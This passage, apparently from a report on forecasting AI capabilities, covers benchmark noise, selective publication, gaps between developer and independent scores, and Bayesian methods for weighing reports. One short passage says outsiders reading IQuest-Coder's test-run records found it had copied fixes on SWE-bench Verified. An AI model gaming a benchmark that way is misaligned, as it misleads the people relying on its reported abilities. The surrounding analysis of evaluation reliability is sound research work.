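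A forecaster predicting a model's score on AIME 2024 needs to consider only the 4.8 points of variation between runs, because the exam is fixed. Averaging ten runs reduces that to 1.5 points. A forecaster using the score to judge the model's general ability at contest mathematics, or to predict its result on next year's exam, also needs to allow for chance in which questions appear.

Published confidence intervals do not always fully account for chance. Balunovic and colleagues gave GPT-5 an average of 91.3% on 130 problems from four contests, plus or minus 2.4 points. They asked each question four times and treated the 520 answers as independent. If the model always gave the same answer to a question, there would be only 130 independent results, and the interval would be plus or minus 4.9 points. For general ability, the right figure is somewhere between the two. Even the narrower interval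 was too wide to separate GPT-5 from Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4, which scored within one point of it.

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* warns that even two averages of five runs each on AIME 2025 may differ noticeably, and that most published comparisons on that exam used only one run.

### The six problems of IMO 2025

A score on an exam with only six problems depends heavily on which problems are chosen. When OpenAI's and Google's systems each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, most of the attention went to the marking. Epoch AI argued that even if every mark was right, the result was weak evidence of progress because of which problems happened to be on the exam.

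The argument uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one at 50, which he calls "brutal". A typical IMO has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50.

AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof solved one rated 40, and by May 2025 Gemini Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30. A system that could only just solve problems rated 25 would therefore be expected to score 35, and so would one that could solve problems rated 45. On a typical exam paper, the first might have scored 28 and the second 42.

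But the ratings describe difficulty for people, and different things can be hard for AI systems. Problem 1 had the lowest rating, 5, because a single geometric insight solves it. None of the public models that MathArena tested could solve it, and the two experimental systems needed paragraphs of algebra in place of that insight. So solving all five problems was somewhat more impressive than it appears from the ratings. Epoch AI also gave the systems credit for reliability, since each had only one submission per problem.

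A forecaster could trust the 35 points completely and still learn little from them about whether AI systems could solve hard olympiad problems. Problems that increased more evenly in difficulty would have been better evidence, even with less careful marking.

### Publishing the best result

Suppose a developer tests eight equally good versions of a model, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of eight random values from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version will look about 7 points better than it is. With two versions the expected error is about 3 points, and with 32 it is about 10. This can happen without any dishonesty, and the developer may believe the score. If the developer tested the same version again on new questions, the advantage would disappear on average.

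This differs from counting the best of several attempts at each question, because the published figure is the score from one ordinary run, and a reader can't tell from it that there were seven other runs.

Versions usually differ in ability, so choosing the highest score also tends to pick a better model. If true ability and chance each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. The top-scoring version will appear about 10 points above average, and on average half of that gap reflects greater ability.

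Singh and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that selective publication can raise scores on a public ranking. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. It let developers test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. The researchers entered two identical copies of a model, and the copies received different scores. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained without improving the model. The gain was larger when the researchers entered two different versions that had both done well in internal tests.

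Small research projects may benefit from luck in the same way. The developers of the OpenRS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the AIME 2024 test ten times, the first of these models averaged 28.9%, compared with 28.7% for the model it was built from. Lucky runs could explain the original gains, although different test settings may have contributed.

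Selection can also make models look worse. MathArena built its Apex set from 12 problems that none of the leading models it tried in August 2025 had solved. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so the models used to choose the problems are at a disadvantage on Apex compared with later models. A trend line through the scores of both groups would exaggerate the progress between them.

Choosing which benchmarks to publish has much the same effect as choosing between versions. A developer might compare its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, where the difference between their scores is random with a standard deviation of 5 points. Its model will lead on about ten. If the developer publishes only those results, readers will see correctly reported scores in which its model leads on every benchmark, by an average of about 4 points.

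Leads based on an average over many tests are often fragile too. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards and checked whether the lead was large compared with its variation between tasks, whether the leader won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether the lead would survive the removal of up to a fifth of the tasks. More than half of the pairs failed at least one of these checks. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, the problem was worst among the ten highest-ranked models, where developers are most likely to claim a record, and using more of the subjects did not help.

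A forecaster can't see the results a developer left out, but earlier announcements show which ones to look for. If a company reported a benchmark for its last three models and omits it for the fourth, the new score may have been disappointing, or the company may have dropped the benchmark for a good reason, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Scores from an outside tester that runs the same set of benchmarks on every model avoid selective publication, because the tester chose the set before anyone knew which model it would favour.

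## How far developers' scores differ from independent ones

To estimate how much developers' scores are usually distorted, researchers compare them with outsiders' scores for the same models on the same benchmarks. Developers' scores were higher by an average of 0.7 points in one set of comparisons and 5.0 points in another.

### Pairing the scores

A matched pair is a developer-reported score and an independent score for the same model on the same benchmark. The reporting gap is the developer's score minus the independent score, in percentage points. If a developer reports 80% and an outside tester gets 77%, the gap is +3. Chance raises some gaps and lowers others, so the average over many pairs shows whether developers' scores tend to be too high.

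Test conditions, chance and selective publication can all create a gap between developers' scores and independent ones. Errors that affect both scores equally don't change the gap. If a model saw the questions in training, for example, both scores will be too high, but the gap can still be zero. Faulty tasks can also distort both scores without creating a gap. The comparison also leaves out benchmarks that the developer chose not to report, because there is no developer's score to compare. A small average gap therefore shows that outsiders can reproduce developers' scores, but those scores may still overstate what the models can do.

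A gap between a developer's score and an independent one doesn't show which is wrong. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* mentions the argument that developers train models to work well with specific tools or in a specific harness. If so, an outsider who uses a different harness may underestimate the model, and the developer's score may be closer to the performance customers get.

Even choosing which two scores to compare can be difficult. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists four scores that DeepSeek has reported for its V4 Pro model on Humanity's Last Exam. The preview version scored 37.7%, or 48.2% with tools, and a later version scored 42.7%, or 60.0% with tools. If an outsider measured 40% without naming the version or saying whether it used tools, DeepSeek's matching score could be as much as 2.3 points lower or 20 points higher.

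Matched pairs are also scarce. Only 8 of the 40 open-weight model reports that Türkoğlu reviewed included any third-party evaluation, so researchers usually have to collect the independent scores elsewhere.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared its own scores on GPQA Diamond with published ones for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. It used the best model it had tested from each developer.

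| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error of Epoch AI's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
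| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap between the developer's score and the independent one by the gap's standard error. Every result fell within ±1, short of the ±1.96 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

These tests could have detected only large gaps. The threshold was 3.9 points for Grok 4, which has the smallest standard error, and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a test would have detected a developer inflating its score by 3 points only about one time in five.

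Together, the eight gaps have a mean of +0.7 points and a standard deviation of 1.6, which gives a 95% interval of −0.7 to +2.0 for the average gap. Mistral's gap doesn't belong in this calculation, because the company never published a GPQA score for its model. Epoch instead used a result from a third-party evaluator that the company had endorsed. Without Mistral, the mean rises to +1.1 and the interval becomes +0.2 to +2.1.

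That suggests a small upward bias, too small to detect by testing any single model. The evidence is thin, because although six of the seven remaining gaps are positive, a split at least that uneven would happen one time in eight if positive and negative gaps were equally likely.

The gaps also vary less than one would expect from the standard errors. Those errors include chance variation from the choice of benchmark questions, but the developers and Epoch used the same 198 questions, so that variation mostly cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

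GPQA Diamond is a favourable case for developers because test conditions hardly affect its scores. Epoch AI warns that its results may not apply to other benchmarks and that the comparison would miss any systematic error in its own testing.

### Donahue's 194 pairs

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) used many more scores and found a much larger gap. Across 194 pairs of developer and independent scores on 15 benchmarks, the developers' were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55. Sam Donahue did the project as a fellow of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, and published it on a website with code and a longer paper.

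The interval also shows roughly how much the gaps vary. Dividing half its width, 1.52 points, by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.78, and multiplying that by √194 gives a standard deviation of about 11 points between pairs. If the gaps were normally distributed with that spread, the developer's score would be lower than the independent one in about a third of the pairs.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), the project's front page, describes the distribution of gaps as skewed to the right, meaning that a minority of large positive gaps pull the mean above the typical gap. This may explain a puzzling remark on the methodology page, *How We Built This*. It gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, whose developer reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond while Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%, and calls this gap of +0.2 points typical of the mean, even though the mean of 5.0 points is 25 times as large.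 The remark could be a mistake, or it could describe the middle of the distribution, in which case most developers' scores would be about right and a few would be far too high.

The way Donahue matched the scores is a bigger problem. The developers' scores came mainly from LLM Stats, a website that collects them. About 97% of the available independent scores came from Artificial Analysis, so if its set-up produces slightly low scores, nearly every pair will be affected. A language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across sources, then helped sort the pairs into three tiers. Gold pairs have the same model, benchmark and test method, Silver pairs are uncertain on one of these, and Bronze pairs have explicitly different methods.

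The average gap of 5.0 points may therefore include many pairs with different test conditions. Suppose half the pairs had matching conditions and an average gap of 1 point, about what Epoch AI's comparison suggests. The other half would then need an average gap of 9 points for the overall average to be 5.0. That is plausible, since tools alone added 8 to 20 points on Humanity's Last Exam for the five models in the earlier table.

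Donahue's own audit of the method found 27 problems. The serious ones included a bias towards reasoning versions of models and arbitrary rules for identifying outliers. The full paper lists all 27 and is where to look for the number of pairs in each tier and the average gap among Gold pairs alone. If that average is close to 1 point, the project's result agrees with Epoch AI's.

The project found no significant difference between US and Chinese developers. Its front page gives a p-value of 0.29 for the comparison and its About page gives 0.13, both well above the usual threshold of 0.05. That is a reason not to apply a larger correction to Chinese developers' scores by default, but the gaps vary so much that the comparison could easily miss a difference of a few points.

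### Disagreement between reporters

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues audited about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark, and their scores diverged in 94 of these (51.9%).

A group counts as divergent if its highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the possible range, or more than 5 points on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%. The threshold is the same for every benchmark and makes no allowance for chance.

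On a short exam, chance alone often produces a gap of more than 5 points between testers. The smallest DeepSeek R1-Distill model's scores on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points from run to run. Two testers who each ran the model once under identical conditions would differ by more than 5 points about 46% of the time. With three testers, the highest and lowest scores would differ by that much about 74% of the time, so a group of scores is more likely to count as divergent when more organisations report. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, two testers of a model that solves 80% of them would differ by more than 5 points at most 5% of the time.

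Matching errors add to the disagreement. The software that matched names across sources identified the right benchmark in only 77.4% of a sample, so some groups probably combine scores from different tests. Test conditions also differ, but readers usually can't tell by how much. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, none of the developers' entries gave the temperature or the limit on output length.

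The 51.9% also depends on a narrow choice of groups. Reuel and colleagues report that only 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs with several reporters showed a divergence. Most of the other pairs probably had no measure reported by two organisations. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with thousands of questions, 166 models had scores from at least two organisations, and only 6 of them had divergent scores.

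None of these figures shows that developers report scores that are too high. Even if gaps averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, 51.9% of them would be larger than 5 points in one direction or the other. In one of the audit's examples, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, and neither organisation developed the model. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models.

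In another example, the developer's score appears to be the lower one. LLM Stats lists GPT-5 at 84.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while Artificial Analysis reports 98.9%. If the 84.7% came from OpenAI, the reporting gap would be −14.2 points. OpenAI is unlikely to have understated its own model's score by that much, so the two figures probably describe different settings or question sets. LLM Stats was Donahue's main source of developers' scores, so mismatches like this one would increase the spread of his gaps.

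### DeepSeek V4 on two sets of benchmarks

Outside testers can check a developer's choice of benchmarks by running their own set. CAISI (2026) did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its overall set in advance, so it did not choose the benchmarks after seeing where the model did badly.

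DeepSeek's individual scores were much closer to CAISI's than this difference might suggest. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek reported 90.1%, according to SemiAnalysis, and CAISI measured 90.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 73.6%. CAISI notes that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its system prompt, agent software and token budget. CAISI also used only 489 of the 500 tasks. Because the test conditions differed, the 7-point gap is weak evidence that DeepSeek inflated its score.

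The larger disagreement came from which benchmarks each side used. The table compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, using only CAISI's own measurements.

| Benchmark | Subject | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4 Pro's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% | +1 |
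| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | −14 |
| PortBench | Software | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% | −17 |

V4 Pro matched or beat the American model on mathematics and science but scored well below it on cybersecurity, abstract puzzles and PortBench, a private test of translating programs between languages. DeepSeek had not reported scores for any of the last three benchmarks in the table, so a forecaster could have confirmed every score it published and still overestimated the model.

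CAISI's eight-month estimate also depends on how it chose and weighted its benchmarks. It weighted five subjects equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, counted as much as all three mathematics contests combined. CAISI developed PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond itself, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. But the ARC Prize Foundation made ARC-AGI-2, and V4 Pro did as badly on that as on CAISI's own tests. On Epoch AI's capability index, which uses a different set of benchmarks, Chinese models lag by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Because that average covers many models, it makes the eight-month estimate more credible but doesn't confirm it for V4 Pro.

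The pattern was similar two months later, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai had also claimed that the model's coding ability lay roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but this did not hold on PortBench, a test Z.ai could not have prepared for. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

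An independent evaluator can easily create a gap by accident. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai had published, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. If CAISI had used its own prompt instead, Z.ai's mathematics scores might have looked inflated.

### Scores that nobody could reproduce

Occasionally a developer's score is wrong. The best-known case is Reflection 70B, which Matt Shumer, the head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced in September 2024 as the best open model in the world. Anyone could download it, and within days Artificial Analysis and others found that it did much worse than announced. On some tests it scored below the Meta model it was based on. A version that the developers hosted privately did better, so outsiders had conflicting results for a while. The developers later traced part of the discrepancy to a bug in their scoring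 code that wrongly counted some answers as correct.

IQuest-Coder is a more recent and milder case. Its makers lowered its SWE-bench Verified score by about 5 points. Both times, a little-known developer claimed to beat much larger rivals but released enough for outsiders to check the claim. Outsiders exposed Reflection 70B by running it. For IQuest-Coder, they read the published records of its test runs and found that it had copied fixes. If a developer released neither the model nor such records, a false score would probably take longer to detect.

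The studies give little evidence of how often developers' scores are badly wrong. Epoch AI found no such failures among eight models, but if 31% of developers' scores were badly wrong, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in eight. Donahue's project flags extreme gaps separately to keep data-entry errors from distorting the results, but this may also set aside real failures. A forecaster therefore has to rely on judgement. A reasonable starting point is a 1% or 2% chance that a score is badly wrong for an established developer on a benchmark it has reported before, and perhaps 10% for an unknown developer that claims a record.

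### A range for the average gap

Most of the disagreement between the studies disappears when comparisons made under matched test conditions are separated from those that weren't. Epoch AI compared scores on a test where conditions matter little and found a gap of about 1 point. CAISI reproduced two developers' results on the same test. Donahue combined 15 benchmarks, allowed test methods to differ, and found a gap of 5 points. Reuel and colleagues measured how far scores differed but not which were higher, so their audit is evidence of a wide spread but can't be used to estimate the average gap.

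| Test conditions | Best estimate of the average gap | Cautious range for the average | Standard deviation between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | +1 point | 0 to +2 | about 3 |
| Unmatched or undisclosed | +5 points | +2 to +9 | about 10 |

For matched conditions, the range for the average comes from the seven developer-reported scores on GPQA Diamond. The standard deviation in the table is larger than the 1.6 points observed across all eight models. Eight gaps are too few to measure a spread well (the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 1.1 to 3.3 points), and other benchmarks are probably harder to reproduce, so the table uses a value near the top of that interval. On an exam of 30 questions, chance alone can make the spread larger than 3 points.

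For unmatched conditions, the best estimate of the average gap is Donahue's average. The top of the range is 9 points, the average gap that the unmatched pairs would need to produce his overall average if half of his pairs were matched. The bottom is the top of the matched range, since different conditions are unlikely to make the average gap smaller. The estimated standard deviation is 10 points, slightly below the 11 implied by his interval because matching errors probably account for some of the spread. With an average gap of 5 points and this standard deviation, about 3 in 10 developers' scores would still be lower than the independent ones.

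These averages are for cases where a forecaster knows nothing more specific. If the developer used tools and the independent tester did not, the measured effect of tools on that benchmark is a better guide than the general 5 points. The ranges also don't apply close to 100%, where scores have little room to differ. Applying the ranges to models that outsiders can't test is an extrapolation, because every matched pair comes from a model that someone outside the company could run.

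## Combining several reports into one estimate

A forecaster estimating a new model's benchmark score may have a trend in earlier scores, the developer's announcement and perhaps an independent run. The three rarely agree, so the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Three policies

The strictest policy is to count only verified scores, as the ARC Prize Foundation does on its official leaderboard. A score is verified only if the foundation tested the system itself on its hidden tasks, because other testers differ in the tasks and prompts they use and in many other ways. The foundation also has a community leaderboard for outsiders' systems. According to its *ARC AGI Community Leaderboard*, it doesn't display self-reported scores even there, because they are "untrustworthy by design".

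ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* provides the best evidence for this policy. It compares scores on public and hidden tasks for several systems from 2024 and earlier. Icecuber, a program that had won a past competition, scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the hidden ones. Claude 3.5 scored 21% and 14%, and an approach by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. The public tasks in that version of the benchmark are easier, which explains part of the drops. Still, nobody could have told from the public scores which of them would hold up, and no single discount would have corrected all three.

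The policy leaves some data missing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on that model because Anthropic insisted on keeping users' prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the hidden tasks. A leaderboard can leave the model's row blank, but a forecaster still has to give a probability, and one who ignores the developer's score has only the trend to rely on.

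Verified scores also vary by chance. ARC Prize runs each test once, and its ARC-AGI-2 test set for commercial models has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For a model that solves half of such tasks, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points.

Much news coverage accepts developers' scores at face value, as do developers when they copy a rival's published scores into their own comparison tables. The case for this is that developers publish first, know how to run their own models, and have reported scores on GPQA Diamond close to independent ones. Independent testers can also get a low score by using worse settings. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with an error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings. For a customer who would use Anthropic's settings,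 65% was the better estimate.

The third policy is to accept every report that can be traced to the people who ran the test, correct it for the bias expected from that source, and widen its uncertainty. This uses all the evidence. The other two policies are extreme cases of it, since assuming no bias and no uncertainty about the bias means taking the score at face value, and assuming unlimited uncertainty means ignoring the score. However, the forecaster has to estimate the size of the bias, often partly by guessing, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose a bias that produces it. Writing down the bias before seeing the score helps prevent that.

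### A model of a reported score

The third policy can be written as an equation:

reported score = true score + source bias + condition effect + random error

| Term | Meaning | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| True score | The model's average over many runs under the conditions stated in the forecaster's question | Unknown: this is what the forecaster wants to estimate |
| Source bias | How far this source's scores tend to exceed independent ones when test conditions match | Matched pairs, preferably for the same developer and benchmark |
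| Condition effect | The change in score caused by differences between the tester's conditions and the stated ones | Tests of the same model under both conditions, or zero if the conditions match |
| Random error | Chance variation from run to run | The number of questions and runs |

The forecaster estimates the true score by subtracting the expected bias and condition effect from the reported score. The forecaster then combines the uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes that the errors are unrelated.

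The average gap of 5 points for unmatched or undisclosed conditions already includes condition effects, so a forecaster who uses it as the bias shouldn't subtract those effects again.

### A worked example

The inputs in this example are illustrative, and each ± is one standard deviation. Before the developer's announcement, a forecaster predicts from the trend that a new model will score 52 ± 6. The developer then reports a score of 62 under the conditions specified in the question, so the condition effect is zero. The forecaster assumes a source bias of 3 ± 5 and a sampling error of 3.

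The corrected report is 62 − 3 = 59, with an uncertainty of √(5² + 3²), or 5.8. To combine it with the trend, the forecaster weights each estimate by one over its squared uncertainty, so that more precise estimates count for more:

(52/6² + 59/5.8²) / (1/6² + 1/5.8²) = 55.6

The uncertainty of the result is 1/√(1/6² + 1/5.8²), or 4.2. The combined estimate is 55.6 ± 4.2, with a 95% range of about 47 to 64.

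Suppose an independent tester runs the model under the same conditions and gets 54 ± 3. Adding this as a third estimate gives 54.5 ± 2.4. The independent run has about two-thirds of the total weight, and the developer's share drops from about half to about a sixth.

The forecaster can also use the independent run to update the estimate of the developer's bias. The same method changes that estimate from 3 ± 5 to 6.3 ± 3.1. The forecaster should start from the new estimate when the same developer next reports a score on this benchmark, unless the gap turns out to have a cause that won't recur, such as an unusual harness.

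If the developer had used a harness that the forecaster expected to add 4 ± 3 points, the corrected score would be 55 ± 6.6. Without the independent run, the combined estimate would then be 53.4 ± 4.4.

### How much depends on the bias

Only the assumed bias changes in the next table. The trend, the reported score of 62 and the sampling error stay the same. The rows for matched and unknown conditions use the averages and spreads from the comparison of developers' and independent scores. Those spreads already include some chance variation, so the uncertainties in these two rows are slightly too wide.

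| Treatment of the developer's report | Assumed bias | Corrected report | Combined with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | none | 62 ± 3 | 60.0 ± 2.7 |
| Matched conditions | 1 ± 3 | 61 ± 4.2 | 58.0 ± 3.5 |
| Worked example | 3 ± 5 | 59 ± 5.8 | 55.6 ± 4.2 |
| Unknown conditions | 5 ± 10 | 57 ± 10.4 | 53.2 ± 5.2 |
| Ignored | not needed | not used | 52 ± 6 |

The same announcement can thus support any estimate from 52 to 60, depending on its average bias and how uncertain the forecaster is about that bias. If the bias is 3 points on average, raising the uncertainty about it from 2 to 10 points lowers the combined estimate from 57.1 to 53.7, because the forecaster relies less on the announcement and more on the trend.

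An independent run makes the estimate much less sensitive to the assumed bias. Without one, changing the bias from 0 ± 5 to 5 ± 5 lowers the estimate by 2.6 points. With the run of 54 ± 3 included, the same change lowers it by 0.9 points. Two forecasters who disagree about a developer's honesty will therefore gain more from finding an independent run than from arguing about the bias.

### Counting one report four times

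Suppose no independent run exists, but three news articles repeat the developer's score of 62. A forecaster who enters the announcement and the articles as four separate reports gets an estimate of 57.7 ± 2.6. The correct estimate is still 55.6 ± 4.2, because the articles contain no new measurement.

The false precision is more harmful than the two-point shift. With the correct estimate, the true score has about a 9% chance of being below 50. With the quadruple count, that chance appears to be less than 0.2%, and a forecaster might bet accordingly.

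Even if the developer really does repeat the test, the extra runs add less information than they seem to. If it ran the whole test four times and averaged 62, the sampling error would fall from 3 to 1.5 points, but all four runs would share the same bias. The corrected report would be 59 ± 5.2, and the combined estimate would be 56.0 ± 3.9.

Outside testers can share errors too. Two testers who used the same faulty hosting company would both get low scores, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A forecaster who knows that two runs shared a host, a harness or an AI grader should count them as more than one report but less than two.

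### When the claim is a pass

Some reports give no score and claim only that a system won a gold medal or passed an exam. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that such a claim is true, based on how likely the report would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a system passed. Suppose also that developers in this position announce a pass 90% of the time when their system passed and 10% of the time when it failed. In 100 such cases, 40 systems pass, and 36 of them are announced as passes. The other 60 fail, and 6 of them are also announced as passes. So 36 of the 42 announcements are true, and an announcement raises the forecaster's probability from 40% to 86%.

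If developers announced a pass in 30% of the false cases, there would be 18 false announcements, and the probability would be 36 out of 54, or 67%. The rate of false announcements matters far more here than the rate of true ones. Raising the rate of true announcements from 90% to 100% would only move the earlier estimate from 86% to 87%.

An announcement can be false without being dishonest. For example, a developer might report a gold medal awarded by its own markers when the official markers would have refused it. That report is false for a forecasting question that requires official marking.

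### What silence means

The same rule applies when a developer announces nothing. With the rates of 90% and 10%, silence lowers the probability of a pass from 40% to 7%, since 4 of the 40 passes and 54 of the 60 failures would go unannounced.

That is much too strong if the developer may not have run the test, or may not have published yet. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that it has done both. The announcement rates fall to 45% and 5%, and silence then leaves a 28% chance of a pass. An announcement would still raise the probability to 86%, because it remains nine times as likely after a pass as after a failure. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the developer has tested and published can therefore still be quite sure how to interpret an announcement, but will have little idea how to interpret silence.

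When a developer leaves out a benchmark it usually reports, the omission is stronger evidence of a poor score than other omissions are, unless something else explains it. The missing ARC Prize result for Claude Fable 5, for example, was not evidence that the model did badly. ARC Prize commits to saying when it leaves out one of a model's reasoning levels and why. It also commits to publishing results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. These rules make its omissions easier to interpret than a developer's.

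### Reports that may be worthless

So far the announcement rates have been assumptions. One way to derive them is to allow that a report may have nothing to do with the truth. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed this approach for scientific instruments and witnesses. Their paper *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) examines how test results from partly reliable instruments can support a hypothesis. In their model, a reliable source always reports correctly, and an unreliable one gives a positive report at a fixed rate whatever the truth is.

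Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable developer announces a pass half the time. A true pass then leads to an announcement 90% of the time (80% from reliable developers, plus half of the remaining 20%). A failure leads to one 10% of the time. These are the rates in the first example above, so the 86% follows again. But the announcement now also changes how far the forecaster should trust the developer:

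| Chance of a pass before the announcement | Chance of a pass after it | Chance that the developer is reliable, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 86% |
| 40% | 86% | 76% |
| 5% | 32% | 29% |

In the last row, the claim becomes more credible but its source becomes less so. A reliable developer can announce a pass only if the system passed, which was unlikely, while an unreliable developer could announce one whether or not it passed. Most announcements of such a surprising result would therefore come from unreliable developers. In this model, trust in a source falls whenever the claim's prior probability is lower than the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway, which is 50% here.

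If a separate, equally reliable source also reports the 5% result, the chance that the result is true rises from 32% to 81%, and the chance that the first developer is reliable recovers from 29% to 72%.

An unlikely report can be more credible than a likely one when separate sources agree on it. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose a model failed one problem in a set, and testers report which one. Each tester has a 50% chance of being reliable, and unreliable testers guess. If one tester names a problem, that answer has a 75% chance of being right for a set of two problems and 55% for a set of ten. If two testers separately name the same problem, the chance rises to 90% for two problems and 93% for ten, because two guessers would rarely pick the same problem out of ten. This works only if neither tester has seen the other's answer.

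*The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* objects to a formula by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet that rates a source's reliability with one number. It argues that the formula leaves out relevant details of the particular situation and pushes people towards either extreme scepticism or too much trust. The objection also applies to rating AI developers. A company deserves more trust about a result when it publishes its system's proofs than when it publishes only a total. The forecaster should therefore set the chance of reliability separately for each report, as with the grades for the 2026 olympiad scores.

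### Surprising scores

The chance that a report is worthless also affects how forecasters should treat numerical scores. In the earlier example, the trend was 52 ± 6 and the bias was 3 ± 5. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the report is worthless, in which case the reported score is equally likely to be any number from 50 to 100. The table shows what happens as the reported score rises.

| Reported score | Chance that it is worthless | Estimate without allowing for this | Estimate allowing for it |
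|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6% | 55.6 | 55.4 |
| 75 | 45% | 62.3 | 57.7 |
| 85 | 97% | 67.4 | 52.5 |

The possibility that a report is unreliable hardly matters when the reported score is 62. When the score is 85, the forecaster should almost disregard the report, and the estimate ends up lower than it would have been after a report of 62. The simple weighted average cannot do this, because it moves the estimate by the same fraction of the difference between the prior estimate and the report, however extreme the report is.

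The 97% figure depends heavily on the trend's uncertainty. With a trend of 52 ± 12, the chance that a reported 85 is worthless falls to 48%. Large jumps do happen. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gained 55 points on ARC-AGI-3, and a forecaster with a narrow trend would have dismissed that result if OpenAI had been its only source. Before dismissing a surprising report, it is worth checking how often the trend has missed by that much.

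### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The methods above combine reports about one benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 59 benchmarks to estimate one general ability for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The method adapts item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

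1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. The software estimates every C, D and α together to find values that reproduce the published scores. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models have taken both of their benchmarks.

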